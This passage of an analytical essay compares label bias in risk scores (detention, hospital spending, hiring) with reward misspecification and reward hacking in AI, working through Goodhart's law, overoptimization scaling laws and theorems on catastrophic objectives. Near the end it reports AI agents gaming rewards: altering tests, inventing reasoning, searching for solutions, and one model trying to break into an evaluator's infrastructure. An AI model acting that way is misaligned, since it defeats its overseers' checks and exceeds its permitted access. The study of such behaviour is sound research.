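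The one-step form is less unusual than it seems. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training a language model on human ratings, as developers commonly did at the time, is essentially a contextual bandit problem, the same kind of problem that the exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* addresses. They expected this to change as developers began training models over long conversations and with tools.

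The definition also leaves out the size of the harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that calling two rewards hackable doesn't show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. They propose two reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The other, usually far lower, is the value of a world that develops without any connection to what people want, such as a Minecraft landscape where randomly placed blocks have replaced a city that players built. Harm is catastrophic to the extent that the agent lowers the world's value from the first point toward the second.

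The detention example is mild by this standard. If the court would otherwise detain people at random, using the score leads to two more people reoffending for every 100 detained, the worst result any choice between the areas could produce. If the court would otherwise release everyone, using the score prevents 20 people from reoffending for every 100 detained, but the other 80 would not have reoffended. As Marklund and colleagues remark, a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the first reference point, and few people would call that a catastrophe.

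### Discovery or definition

Recent alignment papers define their problem in terms that include the courtroom case, usually without mentioning it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, say that a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering of outputs. They define the "proxy gap" as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

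where x is a prompt or a situation, y is what the system does, r\* is the true reward and r̃ is the proxy. Let x be the facts about a defendant and y the decision to detain. The average proxy gap is then the reoffending rate minus the rearrest rate, which is 18 percentage points in area A and 10 in area B. This is the earlier formula for label bias, b(X) = E[Y′ | X] − E[Y | X], with the sign reversed.

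Others explicitly include classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat the alignment problem as any difference between what people really want and the proxy a system trains on, and say that this gap "is not new to machine learning". One of their examples is a cow detector that learns from pictures of cows in grassy fields and fails to recognize a cow on sand. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) lists "a classifier score in place of an outcome" among its examples of proxies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a misspecified reward into a part that tracks what people accept and a spurious part. In its small example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive, much as the detention score does.

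Laidlaw and colleagues go further, citing studies of predictive policing, pretrial release and the hospital software as evidence that reward hacking already does harm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also cites the hospital study and calls such behaviour "alarmingly common in real-world deployments". These citations show that some alignment researchers treat the two problems as one, but not that they are right to, since both papers test their methods in other settings, such as traffic control.

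Much of the agreement probably comes from the definitions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's cow detector suffers from an unrepresentative sample, which better-chosen pictures would fix, but they would not fix label bias. In their other classifier example, engineers replace an error measure with a more convenient one. A definition that covers biased labels, poor samples and mathematical shortcuts covers most of the ways machine learning can fail to do what people want, and it has the same weakness as Christian's broad definition of alignment.

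Two measures can be a hackable pair even if nobody acts on a score. We can treat each forecasting model as a policy and its accuracy as its return. In the detention example, giving the model the defendant's area lowers its mean squared error on rearrest by 0.0004 but raises its error on reoffending by 0.0012, so the two measures of accuracy are a hackable pair. Small changes in the set of policies can also make a pair hackable. When 20% of people reoffend in both areas, no choice of exactly 100 people to detain produces a reversal. But if the court may detain fewer, it can choose 90 people from the heavily policed area, who account for 9 rearrests and 18 reoffenders, or 100 from the other area, who account for 5 and 20. The pair is then hackable, because the first group has more rearrests and the second has more reoffenders.

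Definitions that look alike can also disagree about the same case. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, says that reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for at least one action in one situation. This appears to be the broadest definition of all, yet it excludes the detention example, because rearrest underestimates reoffending in both areas. If the developers multiplied all the risk scores by 2.75, so that their average matched the reoffending rate, the score for area B would be 27.5%, well above the true 20%. The court would still detain exactly the same people. (Singha also treats goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded, as another name for reward hacking, which hides a difference that matters for advanced AI.)

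*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), considers only agents that are rewarded for outcomes, however they achieve them, and that know their environment well enough to find the best policy for the proxy objective. It gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads such an agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour remains safe. It describes most examples of reward hacking in earlier research as benign and usually fixable by changing the objective. A risk score fits the paper's description of a misspecified objective, but the danger depends on an ability to find effective policies, which a risk score lacks.

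Meeting a definition that nearly every proxy meets is not much of a discovery. It would be more impressive if a result that researchers proved for agents gave the right answer about a risk score, and at least one does. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much an agent's true reward changes when it moves away from the base policy:

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × D)

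Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, D measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations. Their method optimizes the part in brackets, so it moves away from the base policy only when the gain on the proxy exceeds the penalty.

In the detention example, switching from random selection to the highest scorers gains about 0.06 on the proxy, which is less than the penalty of about 0.08. Under this method, the court would therefore ignore the score and keep choosing at random, which is correct because using the score lowers the true return. If arrests tracked crime perfectly, r would be 1, the penalty would vanish and the court should follow the score. A theorem about agents in simulated traffic thus gives sensible results for a two-number forecast, which suggests that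 the two problems share a real structure and not just similar wording.

But the court could use the advice only if it knew r. Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting that designers choose, with lower values giving more protection against a bad proxy, and train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with r. Researchers can calculate r in a simulation because they wrote both the proxy and the true reward, but a court would need a record of who really reoffended.

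## The objection that label bias is a data-quality problem

Critics of Christian's thesis can point to that missing record. If the court had a complete list of who reoffended, developers could train the same formula on it with the same program and get correct forecasts. The program already finds the rule that best fits the labels, so the errors come from the labels, and correcting them requires better record-keeping, not a theory of machine goals. On this view, a biased risk score has little to do with misaligned AI.

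The detention example supports this point. Replacing the rearrest rates with the true reoffending rates reverses the court's choice without any other change to the system.

### Who blames the data

The best-known statement of this view came out of an argument on Twitter in June 2020. Someone had given a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a network trained on mostly white faces, and LeCun said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

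LeCun denied that he had blamed bias on data alone. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account of the exchange in The Gradient (2020), he pointed out that he had not written "only", and he listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that data was now the main cause, because engineers used to design a model's features by hand, whereas newer models learn their own from raw inputs.

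So LeCun's considered view is weaker than the objection. His example is also of a different kind, because the problem was too few faces of some groups, not mislabelled faces. PULSE's creators blamed the same imbalance. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained on a more diverse collection, accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* applies the objection to hiring. It concludes that Amazon's abandoned tool had nothing wrong with its computations and had simply learned from biased data, citing a workforce that was 60% male and an upper management that was 74% male. But just before that, it describes a different problem, in which a company trains software on evaluations and promotions from a world that favours men. If the company balanced its records between men and women, the evaluations in them could still be unfair.

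### Three faults under one name

"Bad data" can mean at least three things. Let Y be the true target, as before. Let Q be the outcome that developers decide to predict, and Q′ the record of Q that they use as the label. If all of these are on the same scale, the error in a model's forecast f(X) is the sum of three parts:

f(X) − E[Y | X] = (f(X) − E[Q′ | X]) + (E[Q′ | X] − E[Q | X]) + (E[Q | X] − E[Y | X])

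The first part is the difference between the forecast and the average label for people with facts X. It is large when the developers have too few cases or the wrong kind, and more data usually reduces it. The second part is error in recording the chosen outcome, which only better measurement can reduce. The third part is the difference between the outcome the developers chose and the one they wanted, which would remain even with unlimited cases and flawless records. Label bias, b(X), is the sum of the second and third parts.

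Face recognition mostly has the first fault. Companies can retrain their models on a more varied set of faces, and Prospect reports that models trained on better data are more accurate on darker faces.

The problem with using health spending to measure need is almost entirely the third fault. The spending figures were accurate, and adding figures from a million more patients would only reinforce the software's underestimate of how much care Black patients need.

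A company knows exactly whom its recruiters interviewed, so a model trained to imitate them has accurate labels, but those labels record the recruiters' choices rather than the applicants' quality. *Michael is better than Mehmet* notes that past decisions often reflect the patterns employers want to avoid. The results of *Hiring as Exploration* suggested that the company it studied also had too little data on Black and Hispanic applicants, which is a separate problem.

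Rearrest is the hardest case to classify, because the type of error depends on what the developers say they are predicting. If they say "new crimes", the error is in measurement, because arrests are a poor record of crime. If they say "new arrests", the records are nearly perfect and the error is in the choice of outcome. When the wording in the Public Safety Assessment's documents changed from "new criminal activity" to "new criminal arrest", the error moved from the second part of the sum (measurement) to the third (choice of outcome), but no one's score changed.

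Better records would therefore fix the bias in rearrest scores only if they covered crimes that police never hear about, so this solution works in principle but is of little use to a county. More accurate records of health spending would not fix the bias in scores that predict spending.

### Collecting more of the same labels

Developers often try to fix bias by collecting better data, whatever the cause. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* calls the case for large, diverse and representative datasets a truism among researchers on algorithmic fairness, though how to collect them remains an unsolved problem.

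In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li and colleagues tested this remedy on biased labels. They used active learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled cases, selects which cases someone should label next, and trains again. They compared five selection methods. One selects cases at random, and another selects those where the model's predictions are least certain. The other three are also designed to be fair, for example by drawing extra cases from whichever group the model currently serves worse.

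The first experiment used American census data from 1994. The label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of men and a tenth of women. The label measured income well, but the researchers supposed that someone wanted it to stand for something else, such as what people's skills deserve. They simulated that target by randomly switching about a quarter of the lower-earning women to the higher class, so that women's share matched men's. The models trained only on the real incomes. Each began with five women and five men and acquired up to 200 labels, one at a time. The researchers repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

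One of the fairness-minded methods seemed to work when judged by recorded income. The model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels were added. Judged by the simulated target, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. The results were similar for the share of people truly in the high-income class that the model found. A developer watching the recorded labels might have stopped after about 80 new ones, when men and women looked nearly equal, even though the gap on the target was growing.

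The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each rated for offensive language by about ten people from a pool of 170. Li and colleagues labeled each tweet with the rating from whichever of its raters had the worst record on tweets in African American English compared with other tweets. For the true target, they used majority votes from people told to judge words in context. The model started with ten tweets and added ten in each of 60 rounds. Under one common method, the gap in accuracy between dialects shrank on the biased labels and grew on the majority-vote labels.

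Biased labels do this partly by misdirecting the search for the group the model serves worse. In the census data, a method that looks for that group would pick men and then use its labelling budget on more of them. Biased labels also mislead anyone choosing between methods. Requesting labels for the least certain cases looked like the fairest of the five methods in the census data but was the least fair on the simulated target.

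Both experiments favour this conclusion by design. No model could identify from the census data which women the researchers had picked at random, so some of the lower accuracy for women was inevitable. The tweet labels were a deliberate worst case. Li and colleagues show only that collecting data can make things worse when the labels are wrong, and they do not say that collecting it is pointless.

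They also argue that nobody can find label bias by inspecting the data alone, because it exists only relative to what the developers want to predict. This conceptual point is a stronger reply to the objection. The same column of incomes that accurately records pay is a biased measure of skill, so someone who calls these data "bad" is already judging them against a purpose.

### Whether the model adds anything

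The objection also assumes that a model passes on the faults in its data and adds none. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, disputed this in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021). She argues that rebalancing the data takes substantial resources and works only if developers know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and have complete labels for those features and their proxies. Design choices also affect harm, she argues, and changing them may take fewer resources. For example, how long developers train a model and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that protects individuals' records, can both affect accuracy for groups with few cases in the data.

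Some of her evidence comes from an experiment on pruning, which means deleting most of a trained network's weights so that it runs on cheaper devices. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the network misclassified men as blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for everyone else. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures.

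The contrast is smaller than it looks from those percentages. The rate for men started at 0.93%, so it rose by less than half a percentage point. The network also missed more blond women after pruning, and counting both kinds of mistake, errors rose by about a quarter for each sex. The clearest increase was for a smaller group, older men, for whom total errors rose by 49%. Still, the photographs and labels were the same before and after pruning, so the change in how errors were distributed came from the design.

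This refutes the claim that a model merely reflects its data, but it does not refute the critic of Christian, because the hair-colour labels were the target in this experiment and pruning therefore affected only the first part of the sum. The simpler health model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built supports Hooker better, because it reduced the harm from a bad label by leaving out some inputs.

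In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) asks whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson separates two questions that people tend to merge when they blame the data, namely where in a system the bias arises and who is responsible for it. Finding the fault in a dataset does not show whether the people who collected it, or those who chose to use it, were careless.

Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which is broader than arithmetic alone but narrower than a whole institution. Alphabetical order is harmless in most tasks, but it put some pupils at a disadvantage when Toronto-area schools used it to assign online classes in 2020. The schools ran short of teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. The list of names had no errors, so better data would not have prevented the delay.

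The protest was about the grades British pupils received after the pandemic cancelled their 2020 exams. Officials had used a model to adjust teachers' grades, and it relied so heavily on each school's past results that a pupil at a school with no previous A\* could not receive one. Stinson argues that the fault lay in how the model used a school's past results to limit individual pupils' grades. On this view the training data were not to blame, because they included every school's results and exam marks are probably less biased than teachers' grades.

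Stinson's cases establish that bias can arise outside the data, but they also show that the choice of where to locate it can be arbitrary. Stinson places YouTube's decision to optimise for viewers' engagement in the design of the algorithm, but attributes the problem with conviction records to a subtle selection bias in the data, because police and judges do not choose at random whom to stop, suspect and believe. Yet in both cases developers used an accurate record of one thing to stand in for another. LaCroix attributes the use of arrests in predictive policing to the objective.

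A system can also do harm when its owner sees no fault in the data or the objective. Andrew Ng's letter *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* imagines software that sets interest rates for payday loans using perfectly unbiased data. Lenders in California could charge 459% on a two-week loan of $100, and Black Americans used such loans disproportionately, so even an unbiased model would hurt them most. The model does what the lender wanted, so the objection is to the lender's decision to build it.

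### A repair that both sides can claim

When Obermeyer's team replaced spending with chronic illness as the prediction target, the ranking of patients improved. A critic of Christian can count this as a data fix, since the developers would keep the same patients and learning program and replace one column of data, without asking what the software was optimizing for.

Christian can answer that nobody corrected any data, since the spending figures were right. The model was instead trained to predict a different outcome, and that is a change of objective. Both descriptions are accurate. Training minimizes the average of L(f(x), y), where y is the label. Replacing the label changes this expression but not the penalty rule L, so whether the objective changed depends on which of the two "objective" refers to.

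The same ambiguity affects a recent philosophy paper's verdict on COMPAS. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* treats a system as misaligned when the objectives people put into it do not match human values. The objective is usually a loss function, which measures how far the system's behavior is from what its makers want. But Boge adds that misalignment can have other sources, such as skewed training data. His example is COMPAS, which he calls misaligned though "not specifically due to an inappropriate loss function". He says that it inherited racial bias from training on past court decisions.

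That last statement does not match the developer's account. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), written for agencies considering the tool, says the outcome for the general recidivism scale was any arrest within two years. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines the tool's violent felony scale as the likelihood of an arrest within three years. Court decisions may still enter through the inputs, because COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal history. But the tool did not learn to imitate judges the way a hiring model learns to imitate recruiters.

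If a court wants to know who will commit crimes, a loss function that measures distance from arrests is inappropriate by Boge's own definition, because it does not measure distance from what the court wants. COMPAS is then an example of the source of misalignment that Boge says was not to blame. His conclusion holds only if "loss function" means the penalty rule and leaves out the label.

Boge's main example supports Christian better. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and its training mostly rewards placing atoms close to where they really are. Biologists also want to understand which forces fold a protein and how it folds so quickly, but nothing in the loss function encourages that. More accurate protein structures would not close this gap between the objective and the aim. Boge worries about misalignment that nobody intended, and this case does not worry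 him much because researchers made the trade knowingly and learned a great deal from it. By that standard, the hospital software is a worse case than a rearrest score whose makers know its limits.

### Rewards that people learn from examples

"Bad data" distinguishes biased labels from misspecified rewards only if it does not also describe the rewards. The points in CoastRunners came from a rule that somebody wrote, not one that the agent learned from records, yet they had the same fault as health spending. The game's count of the targets that the boat hit was quite accurate, but targets were the wrong thing to count.

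The contrast disappears altogether when developers learn the reward from examples. Suppose a company takes the classifier from the tweet experiment and uses it to train a chatbot, subtracting points whenever the classifier flags a reply as offensive. The raters' mistakes about African American English are now part of the reward function, and the chatbot can raise its score by avoiding inoffensive phrases from that dialect. This is reward misspecification, and its cause is label bias. Adding more labels from the same raters could make the reward worse, while labels from people who judge words in context would improve it. (Developers of language models commonly learn rewards from human ratings, which raises difficulties of its own.)

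*Hiring as Exploration* contains a real case in which the same hiring decisions were used as one model's label and another model's reward. A critic who calls prejudice in the label a data-quality problem must say the same of prejudice in the reward. Calling label bias a data-quality problem is then no reason to deny that it is an alignment problem.

A critic can still make the narrower objection that the remedy for label bias may not carry over to advanced AI. People chose rearrest, recruiters' decisions and health spending as labels and can replace them. When a hospital's developers train on illness instead, the software ranks patients by predicted illness and cannot act on any flaw in the new label. The bicycle was different because, as Wiblin observed, closing one loophole in a reward tends to reveal another. The critic can accept premise 3's claim about structure, concede that the faults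 sometimes share a cause, and still doubt premise 4, which requires the remedy to carry over.

Even this contrast is one of degree, because a model trained on rearrest also comes to rely on whatever inputs predict the flaw in the records, as it did with neighbourhood. But a model with only three inputs has few others to rely on.

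## What stronger optimization does to a wrong target

A risk score ranks people who are already on a court's list. However bad the score is, the court can only choose from that list, which limits the damage. A capable agent, by contrast, can try actions that its designers never considered, and training rewards it for finding the ones that score highest. Critics of Christian's thesis can therefore accept that biased labels and misspecified rewards are both wrong targets, and still say that the danger comes from the agent's search for high-scoring actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly distinguishes current "weakly strategic" systems from possible "strongly strategic" ones, although it treats misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not just the result of poor engineering.

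A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose one in every 1,000 options is harmful but earns a very high proxy reward. A system that picks the highest scorer among 10 random options will pick a harmful one about 1% of the time. With the same flawed reward function, it will pick a harmful one 63% of the time from 1,000 options and almost always from 10,000.

### Four ways a measure can fail

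The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. In its usual modern form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four effects with different causes.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Let G be the goal and M the measure, with M = G + noise. Options with a very high M tend to combine a high G with lucky noise, so G is usually lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If G and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of M brings, on average, this much extra G:

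Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, selecting harder still improves the target, but by only half as much as it improves the measure.

Label bias can be worse, because it isn't independent noise. Rearrest depends on policing as well as crime, which fits Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a measure with an extra cause that its user has ignored. If S is the error, so that M = G + S, the average change in G for each extra point of M is

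(Var(G) + Cov(G, S)) / Var(M)

This is negative if the label undercounts crime badly enough in the places with the most crime. In the detention example, it equals −1.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure changes that relationship. If a company builds enough windmills in a windy place, the windmills can alter the wind so much that the old records no longer apply. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a well-known story, possibly untrue, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

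| Effect | What it requires | Whether a static risk score can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection by an imperfect measure | Yes, whenever a court acts on the ranking |
| Extremal | Selection that reaches unfamiliar cases | Sometimes, with very unusual defendants or in a new county |
| Causal | An action that changes how measure and goal are related | Only through what courts and police do with the score |
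| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals | Only through people who try to game the score |

Training pushes an agent toward extreme cases if they score well, whereas a court sees such cases only when they happen to come before it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. The flaw in one option out of 1,000 is a crude example of such a tail. Errors in a risk score are limited, because a rearrest rate and a reoffending rate can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

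### What the theories assume

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective is bound to end badly. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another. The robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can, and nobody changes the objective.

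Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total is 20, the highest possible. It continues past that point because it can still raise revenue and engagement. If no feature can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

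The loss in this version is limited because the neglected features can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Strictly, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) Second, some feature missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds whichever features the objective includes. A court that picks 100 people from a list doesn't meet the second condition, since even its worst choice does limited harm.

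They also describe two remedies. Designers can prevent the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out, or they can replace the objective at regular intervals with one that covers what matters most at the time. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. Neither remedy requires a complete objective, which matters for premise 4 because the most direct repair for a biased label was to find a better one.

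In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied a different fault, rewarding a step toward a goal as if it were part of the goal. Their agent moves between three states. It gains nothing in the common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. The common state leads to an intermediate state, where the agent loses 1 point, and that state leads to the goal, where it gains M points. The agent then returns to the common state.

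Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designers give the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. An agent that stays there forever earns 1 point a step from this reward, compared with 0.21 for completing rounds. By the true reward it loses 1 point a step, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as β in the mixture

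(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where the value of a state includes the rewards it leads to later. They proved that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The two-point error is only a tenth of the prize, M, but it is more than ten times what the intended policy earns per step. An agent that perfectly optimizes a wrong reward can lose per step at most twice the largest error in that reward, and a similar limit applies to a court that selects people by a biased label. The difference is that the agent can gain from the same error at every step. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real rewards. They expect similar trouble wherever large rewards are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit.

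In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues asked how much information designers would have to put into a fixed objective to make it safe. They derived a minimum number of bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the lowest acceptable value of the outcome. V̄ is the average value that results when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, and σ̄ is the spread of that value. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here applied to two weighted coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages. When p is small, the objective has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be impossible.

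The result is very sensitive to these quantities. If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

The results also assume that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Human preferences probably generalize further than that, so the theorem may overstate how much a designer has to specify. The results don't settle what happens when developers train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, which is common practice.

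Marklund and colleagues' last theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy produces a better outcome than an uninformed policy, as long as the designers limit the optimization pressure enough.

### Experiments with fixed rewards

Pan and colleagues built their nine faulty rewards to see what happens as agents become more capable. They kept each reward fixed and varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly, with a change of strategy, so tests of the smaller agents would have given little warning. When cars had to merge onto a highway, for example, agents with small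 networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

In a simulated epidemic, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the faulty reward left out.

Larger networks did not lower the true reward in the other four cases. In one of these, an Atari task whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered it. In the other Atari task, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and Pan and colleagues used the game's own score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more. A stronger search does harm only if it finds a strategy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and under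 some faulty rewards no such strategy is available to the agent.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the rise and fall in detail for language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score answers. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

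They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score R followed these formulas:

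best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and R starts at zero. The true score rises at first, because answers that score higher on the proxy are usually better, and later falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

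This experiment had no label bias, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the true score. That score fell because the proxies had learned it imperfectly, and more comparisons and larger proxies reduced the problem. Of the three parts of forecast error described earlier, this is the one that comes from having too few cases or the wrong kind. It would normally make a risk score slightly less accurate, but here a hard search turned it into a large loss. The result is good evidence for the critics' distinction between ranking and searching, but it also shows that a target can be wrong even when the records are correct. Gao and colleagues point out that real ratings may also differ from what people want, a source of error their set-up leaves out.

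They attribute the eventual fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Under their assumptions about noise, regressional Goodhart alone would slow the true score's rise but never reverse it.

The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimize more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. They tested only these two sizes and warned that their formulas may fail for models capable of adversarial strategies.

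Reinforcement learning now often rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests, as Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of reward hacking. These rewards avoid a reward model's mistakes about quality, but they cover only what the program checks. A model can still earn them by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning, or by altering the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

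Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. In their view, any reward reduces complicated human aims to a simple score, and a stronger search finds the places where the score fails to capture those aims. Recent comparisons of models don't clearly support this hypothesis.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports far higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and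 Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models, so its low cheating rate counts against any simple rule that more capable models cheat more. But the tracker can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their rewards and in what their developers did to discourage cheating. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, varied capability while holding the reward fixed. A developer that improves its rewards faster than its models learn to exploit them could see cheating decline, even if greater capability alone would increase it.

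The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the task. An automated monitor reviewed each model's reasoning and actions. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. AISI thinks that training methods substantially influence the rate. The measured rates are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts.

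Even a low rate can add up. If an agent meets 100 independent chances to cheat in a day and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The harm from each attempt may also grow with capability. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. (Whether models deliberately conceal such behaviour is a separate matter.)

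### When predictions change the records

Among social prediction tools, predictive policing comes closest to this kind of behaviour because its forecasts shape the next round of arrest data, a feedback loop that Christian and LaCroix both warned about. This is an example of causal Goodhart.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published policing algorithm to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm mainly targeted neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When the researchers added simulated crime records in the places the algorithm selected, its forecasts for those places rose further.

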